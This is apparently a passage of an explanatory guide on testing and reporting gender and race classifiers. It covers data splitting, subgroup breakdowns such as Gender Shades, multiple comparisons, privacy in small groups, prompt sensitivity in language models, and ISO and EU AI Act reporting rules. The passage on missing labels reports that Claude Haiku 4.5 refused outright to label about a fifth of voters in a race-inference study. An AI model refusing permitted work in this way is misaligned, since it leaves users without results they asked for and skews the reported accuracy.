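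The 91.97% may also be too high. Each of the 67 non-binary people appears in about 30 images, and the paper doesn't mention keeping all of a person's images on the same side of the split. As with the Tumblr bloggers, the model may have learned to recognise individuals.

Bahiru, Sinshaw and colleagues (2025) later balanced groups within the two usual classes in *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms*. They combined several face collections into one with similar numbers of images for each mix of age, race and gender, leaving out the gender category "other" because they had too little data. Recall for Black women was 72.1% with the new collection, compared with 65.0% for a model trained on FairFace, the better of two existing collections. Recall for White women was almost unchanged, at 78.5% and 79.2%, and overall accuracy was slightly lower. The researchers appear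 to have tested each model on images from its own collection, so some of the difference may come from the test images.

### Split first, then resample

Resampling before the split invalidates the test. If a developer repeats each neutral name 12 times and then sets aside a random fifth of the data for testing, almost every neutral name in the test set also appears in the training data. A model that has only memorised those names will have a neutral recall near 100%. Using SMOTE before the split causes a similar leak, because some synthetic training items lie close to the test items used to generate them.

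The safe order is:

1. Split the real items into training, validation and test parts, keeping all entries for the same name or person together.
2. Resample or weight the training part only.
3. Choose the threshold or decision rule on the validation part, without resampling it.
4. Run the finished classifier on the test part, which contains only real items.

The test part can still include extra neutral names, as in the enriched samples described earlier, as long as they are real names that don't appear in the other parts.

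Many researchers get the order of resampling and splitting wrong. Intharah and colleagues drew a random sample of papers that apply SMOTE and related methods to practical problems, and checked the full text of 110. In 46, the researchers resampled the whole data set before splitting it, and another 23 papers didn't give the order. The survey also describes a review of studies on predicting premature birth, which found more than 20 with near-perfect scores that fell sharply once the reviewers split the data first.

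## Reporting results so that failures show

A developer can build and test a classifier carefully and still publish a table that hides its failures. Earlier sections dealt mostly with classes. This one also covers subgroups, which are sets of people or items that share an attribute, such as age or country of origin, whether or not the classifier predicts that attribute.

In gender tasks, classes and subgroups partly overlap. Women are both a class, because "female" is a label, and a subgroup of the people in the test. Non-binary people are a class only if the tool has a non-binary label. Otherwise they are just a subgroup, and a paper that reports results only for the tool's labels leaves them out.

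The recall for a class can also hide poor results on a subgroup within it. In the invented table, the classifier recognises 453 of the 480 female names, a recall of 94.4%. The 27 errors may be spread evenly across those names. But if 60 of the names are Chinese and all 27 errors fall on them, recall is 55% for the Chinese names and 100% for the rest. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases.

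### Gender Shades

The best-known demonstration comes from Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*. In the spring of 2017 they tested the gender classifiers that Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold as part of their face analysis services. The test set was 1,270 official portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers grouped into lighter and darker. These are the error rates in percent, with group sizes worked out from the published shares:

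| Group | People | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Darker-skinned women | 271 | 20.8 | 34.5 | 34.7 |
| Darker-skinned men | 318 | 6.0 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Lighter-skinned women | 296 | 1.7 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| Lighter-skinned men | 385 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Everyone | 1,270 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Breaking the results down by one attribute at a time would have understated the problem. Microsoft's error rate was 10.7% for all women and 12.9% for all darker-skinned people, but 20.8% for darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the test set but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors, depending on the system.

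The overall figures look this bad only because the researchers chose a balanced set of faces. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, 59.4% of the people are lighter-skinned men and 4.4% are darker-skinned women. If each system kept the error rates in the table, its accuracy on that mix would be 97.8% for Microsoft, 96.7% for Face++ and 94.9% for IBM, and a company could have truthfully published those figures.

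Photo quality is a possible alternative explanation, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on only the 437 South African politicians, whose portraits were of comparable quality. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in this subset and no one else, so photo quality is unlikely to be the main cause. Some of the perfect scores are weak evidence, however. The subset has only about 27 lighter-skinned women, and finding no errors among them is compatible with a true error rate of up to 12%.

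Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies' updated systems made far fewer errors on darker-skinned women, but Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates above 20% for this group. Publishing results by subgroup therefore seems to have pushed the named companies to improve, but not the industry as a whole.

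### Opposite errors in one class

The 2025 audit by Bahiru and colleagues covers age, race and gender. The previous section described its effect on the recognition of Black women. The results for a model trained on UTKFace, one of the two existing collections they used for comparison, are more striking:

| Group | Recall, women | Recall, men |
|---|---:|---:|
| White | 83.0% | 80.1% |
| Black | 55.0% | 92.5% |
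| East Asian | 88.2% | 70.1% |
| Indian | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 86.5% | 65.0% |
| Plain mean | 77.7% | 79.3% |

The model often labels Black women male and Southeast Asian men female, but these errors cancel out in the averages. The means for women and men differ by less than two points, so a report by class alone would show little difference between them.

The difference in recall between the sexes also depends on age. With FairFace, the other existing collection, recall for people in their sixties was 57.9% for women and 88.4% for men. For children aged 3 to 9, recall was higher for girls (83.3%) than for boys (52.4%).

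Bahiru and colleagues also score the collections, and one of their scores shows how averaging can hide an absent class. Their "inclusivity" score is the mean, over age, race and gender, of the fraction of expected groups that appear in the data. They expect three gender groups: male, female and other. A collection with every age and race group but no one in the "other" gender group would score (1 + 1 + 2/3) / 3 = 88.9%, which sounds nearly complete.

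### Scholars who stated their own gender

In these face studies, people other than the subjects usually decided the true labels. Lockhart, King and Munsch (2023), in *Name-based demographic inference and the unequal distribution of misrecognition*, asked subjects for their own labels. They sent a survey to 139,882 scholars who had published articles in sociology, economics and communication, and 19,924 took part. They then ran four gender tools on the respondents' published names.

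The most popular tool, Genderize.io, had an overall error rate of 4.6%. It was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. Given the published group sizes, this implies error rates of about 2% for men and 6.5% for women. It misgendered 43% of Chinese women and 13% of Chinese men.

It was also wrong about all 139 non-binary scholars, because it had only two labels. (A chart in the paper shows 150.) They made up under 1% of the sample but roughly one in six errors. Leaving them out would have lowered the overall error rate to about 3.8%.

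These figures are the best available on how such tools perform on real people, but only 14% of the authors replied, so the overall rate may not apply to other scholars. Lockhart and colleagues think the rates for specific groups are more likely to apply. Because they dropped every name for which a tool gave no answer, the 43% doesn't show how many Chinese women went unlabelled.

### How subgroup gaps can mislead

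Subgroups overlap, so a gap between two of them can come from a third. Genderize.io misgendered 57% of the transgender scholars, but 92% of those errors were on people who are also non-binary. Based on the published percentages, the tool was wrong for only about one in ten of the other transgender scholars. That is still a higher rate than for women overall, but it rests on four or five errors. The main cause of the 57% is the missing non-binary label, so better data on transgender people's names would barely change it.

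Scholars with disabilities were also misgendered more often, but only partly because more of them are non-binary. Among cisgender (not transgender) scholars, the error rate was still 60% higher for those with disabilities.

A gap can also arise by chance, especially between the best and worst of many groups. Suppose a classifier has a true recall of 90% for each of 20 subgroups, and the test set has 40 items from each. On average, the highest measured recall will be about 98% and the lowest about 80%. A report that gives only this 18-point gap would wrongly suggest that the classifier's true recall differs between subgroups.

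The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by that number, so ten comparisons at the 5% level each need a p-value below 0.5%. Lockhart and colleagues cross-tabulated 36 groups, which allows up to 630 pairs, and they call their analysis exploratory. The gap between Chinese women and men is large enough to remain significant after any realistic correction.

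Their finding on parents' education would not survive a correction for even ten comparisons. They tested whether tools that guess race do better for scholars whose parents have a doctorate than for those whose parents did not go to college, and found opposite effects for Black and Indian scholars, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.017. The paper's introduction also reports both effects in the opposite direction from its results section.

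Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real differences harder to detect in rare classes, where small groups seldom provide strong evidence to begin with. It is better to choose the few comparisons that matter before the test and correct only for those. For all other groups, a report can give the counts and intervals and describe any gap as something to investigate further. The lack of a significant difference for a group of 15 people is not evidence that the tool works for them.

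Finally, a gap between groups can shrink because the best-served group does worse. Bahiru and colleagues report that their balanced collection more than halved the largest difference in recall between racial groups. For women, it fell from 19.5 points with FairFace to 8.9. Black women's recall rose by 7.1 points, but East Asian women's fell by 3.5, and that drop accounts for about a third of the narrowing. A report should therefore give the recall for each group as well as the difference.

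### Privacy in tiny groups

The smaller a group, the more its results can reveal about its members. If a university publishes a tool's errors for its two non-binary physicists, colleagues will know who they are. Lockhart and colleagues left out every group with fewer than ten people, to protect respondents and because such small samples are unreliable.

Blanking out a small number in a table doesn't always hide it. Suppose the invented table described people, and the publisher blanked out the 2 in the top row. Anyone could recover it from the row total, since 480 − 450 − 28 = 2. The publisher would also have to hide a second number in that row, then check the columns in the same way.

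Publishing less detail for the small class is often simpler. "The tool recognised 6 of 40 people" shows the failure without breaking the 40 down by age or department. Researchers can also combine several years of data, or let an auditor see the full table under a confidentiality agreement. If they leave a group out, they should say so and explain why, because readers may otherwise assume the tool works for that group.

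### What to publish

Each item in this table guards against a failure described in this or an earlier section:

| Item | What readers could miss without it |
|---|---|
| Confusion matrix with counts | Which labels the misclassified items received |
| Class shares | That accuracy and precision will differ on data with another mix |
| Precision and recall per class, with intervals | A class that fails, or a score based on a handful of items |
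| The worst class, by name | A low score that disappears in an average over many classes |
| Accuracy beside that of a constant answer | That a high score may take no skill |
| Named formulas | That two papers use one name for different quantities |
| Treatment of missing labels | That a tool skipped the hard items |
| Source of the true labels | That the labels may record a guess |
| The prompt, for a language model | That another wording may give other results |

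The first five need little more explanation, but recent studies show how much the other four can matter.

Gender Shades shows why a report should give each metric's formula along with its name. Its results table lists a "positive predictive value" (usually precision) and a "true positive rate" (usually recall), but the numbers fit only if the two are swapped. For darker-skinned women, the table gives Face++ a positive predictive value of 65.5%. If that figure is the recall, the system labelled about 94 of the 271 darker-skinned women male. It also labelled about 2 of the 318 darker-skinned men female, so 98.8% of its "female" labels in this group were right, which matches the figure listed as the true positive rate. Taking the labels as printed would give a precision of about 78%, not 65.5%.

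The error rates in the paper are still correct as the share of each group that a system misclassified, so its main finding stands. But the swap affects Buolamwini and Gebru's claim that Face++'s false positive rate was more than 13 times higher for women than for men, 14.9% against 1.1%. The 14.9% is the share of "male" labels that are wrong. By the usual definition, the false positive rate is 0.7% for the "female" label and 21.3% for the "male" one. A formula beside each column would have made the swap obvious.

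### Missing labels and the source of the true ones

Leaving out the cases a tool didn't label can make it look more accurate than it is, as the voter study by Pipal and colleagues shows. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly identified the race of 89.3% of the voters it labelled, the highest score of any tool. But it labelled only 50.5% of voters, so it was right for 45.1% of all voters, the lowest score. A conventional program called pyethnicity labelled everyone and was right 78.5% of the time. On the voters Haiku had labelled, pyethnicity scored 90.0%, slightly better than Haiku, so Haiku's apparent lead came from labelling voters who were easier to classify.

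Haiku also answered "Unknown" disproportionately often for older Black voters. In the sample, White voters are on average 4.3 years older than Black voters, and Haiku's labels overstated this gap by 6.0 years. A report therefore needs to give the number of missing labels for each true class and, ideally, check whether the unlabelled people differ in other ways.

A report should also give the reason for each missing label. Haiku refused outright to label about 21 of every 100 voters and answered "Unknown" for another 29. Lockhart and colleagues want tools that infer gender from names to distinguish names with little or no data from names with plenty of data but a mixed gender split.

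Gautam and colleagues accept annotators' guesses as true labels only when a study is about how others perceive a person. Gender Shades assigned gender from each politician's name, title and appearance, so it measures whether the systems agree with human perception and can't show how often they misgender people. A report that uses names from a birth register should give the country, the years and the rule for classifying a name as neutral.

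### The prompt

A language model's answers depend on the wording around the question, even when that wording should be irrelevant. Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* with five open models, including GPT OSS 20B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models had to fill in a missing pronoun in 360 sentences such as "The mechanic called to inform the customer that BLANK had completed the repair." The sentence doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender.

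The researchers then added a sentence in front that referred to the customer as "he" or "she". The customer's gender is irrelevant to the mechanic's, but it changed the answers of all five models. In most of them, the customer's gender predicted the chosen pronoun better than anything else the researchers measured. Four of the models had followed gender stereotypes about the roles when given the sentence alone, but this link mostly disappeared once the extra sentence was added.

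A simple habit, such as repeating the last pronoun, would be easy to correct for. Kumar and colleagues used a method that accounts for such overall shifts and found that the models' answers still depended on the irrelevant pronoun in 19% to 52% of the sentence pairs, varying by model. No single correction would fix these cases. The dependence also varied with the order of the options. For GPT OSS 20B, it appeared in more than a quarter of the pairs when the masculine pronoun came first, but in only 3% when the feminine one did.

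The models could choose only between masculine and feminine pronouns, so the study has no direct evidence on a third label. The models are also fairly small, and larger ones may be steadier. But an evaluator who offers "male", "female" and "neutral" can list them in six orders, and has no reason to assume that all six orders give the same neutral recall.

The report should therefore include the full prompt, word for word, with the order of the labels, any text before the question, the exact model version and the settings. Pipal and colleagues tried four wordings on 200 names per task before choosing one, and every wording that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy among the answered names. They also ran the chosen prompt twice on 200 names, and Haiku gave identical labels both times. This kind of check shows that a result is repeatable, but not that it would hold with a different wording.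 To test that, an evaluator has to run several wordings and label orders and publish the range of results.

### A specimen report

This is how the invented classifier's results could look in print. The details about the register are also invented.

| True class | Names | Predicted male | Predicted female | Predicted neutral | Recall (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Male | 480 (48%) | 450 | 28 | 2 | 93.8% (91.2–95.6) |
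| Female | 480 (48%) | 25 | 453 | 2 | 94.4% (91.9–96.1) |
| Neutral | 40 (4%) | 20 | 14 | 6 | 15.0% (7.1–29.1) |
| Precision (95% interval) | | 90.9% (88.1–93.1) | 91.5% (88.7–93.7) | 60.0% (31.3–83.2) | |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Worst class | Neutral: 34 of 40 names missed, 20 of them labelled male |
| Overall accuracy | 90.9% (89.0–92.5) |
| Baselines | 48.0% for always answering "male"; 90.7% for the same classifier without its neutral label |
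| Averages | Macro recall 67.7%; macro F1 69.7%, the mean of the three F1 scores |
| Intervals | Wilson intervals, treating names as independent |
| Missing labels | None; every name received one of the three labels |
| Test set | Random sample of different names from one national birth register, with no name from the training data |
| True labels | Register counts; "neutral" means that girls and boys each make up at least 10% of a name's bearers |
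| Prompt | None, because the classifier is not a language model |
| Not tested | Recall by origin of the name or by decade |

The second baseline is unusual but easy to calculate, and 90.9% would look impressive if it were compared only with the constant answer. The last row matters because this test set could include the 60 Chinese names imagined at the start of this section, and readers couldn't tell from the rest of the report.

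### Standards and law

Published guidance already covers much of this. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed model cards, which are short documents that developers release with a model. It calls for results by subgroup and by combinations of subgroups, as in Gender Shades. Model cards are voluntary, and a developer can publish one with only an overall score.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022), an international specification for assessing classification performance, advises against comparing models by accuracy unless the classes are known to be reasonably balanced. It requires evaluators to justify their choice of average and to account for the number and distribution of test samples. It also recommends trivial baselines, such as always predicting the largest class, but not as the only comparison. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Assessment of Machine Learning Classification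 Performance* (2023) has the identical text.

The advice on accuracy is sound but incomplete. Even on balanced American names, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral had almost the same accuracy but very different recall on the neutral class. The specification puts true classes in columns and predictions in rows, the reverse of the tables here.

ISO will replace the specification with a full international standard, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*. ISO registered the draft on 29 May 2026, and its members are now reviewing it.

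The European Union's AI Act, as published in 2024, goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Their technical documentation must give the accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the system is meant to be used, as well as the overall accuracy. Providers must state which accuracy metrics they used, but the Act doesn't prescribe any. A provider could therefore probably comply by reporting one-versus-rest accuracy, which is 96.2% for the neutral class in the invented table.

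Systems that sort faces by gender probably count as high-risk, because Annex III of the Act lists biometric categorisation by protected characteristics. A tool that predicts gender from names in a bibliography probably doesn't, since a name is not biometric data. Most of the name studies in the earlier sections would therefore be outside these rules.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. One reason for the delay is that the European standards bodies missed their deadlines for the technical standards on how providers can comply. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and were still developing the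 others.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and argues that the amendment mostly gave people more time without fixing the Act. But reporting results by class and subgroup is a small burden. Anyone who can calculate overall accuracy already has the predictions and true labels needed for the confusion matrix. Results by subgroup take more work, because someone has to collect the attributes, ideally by asking people, and keep them safe.
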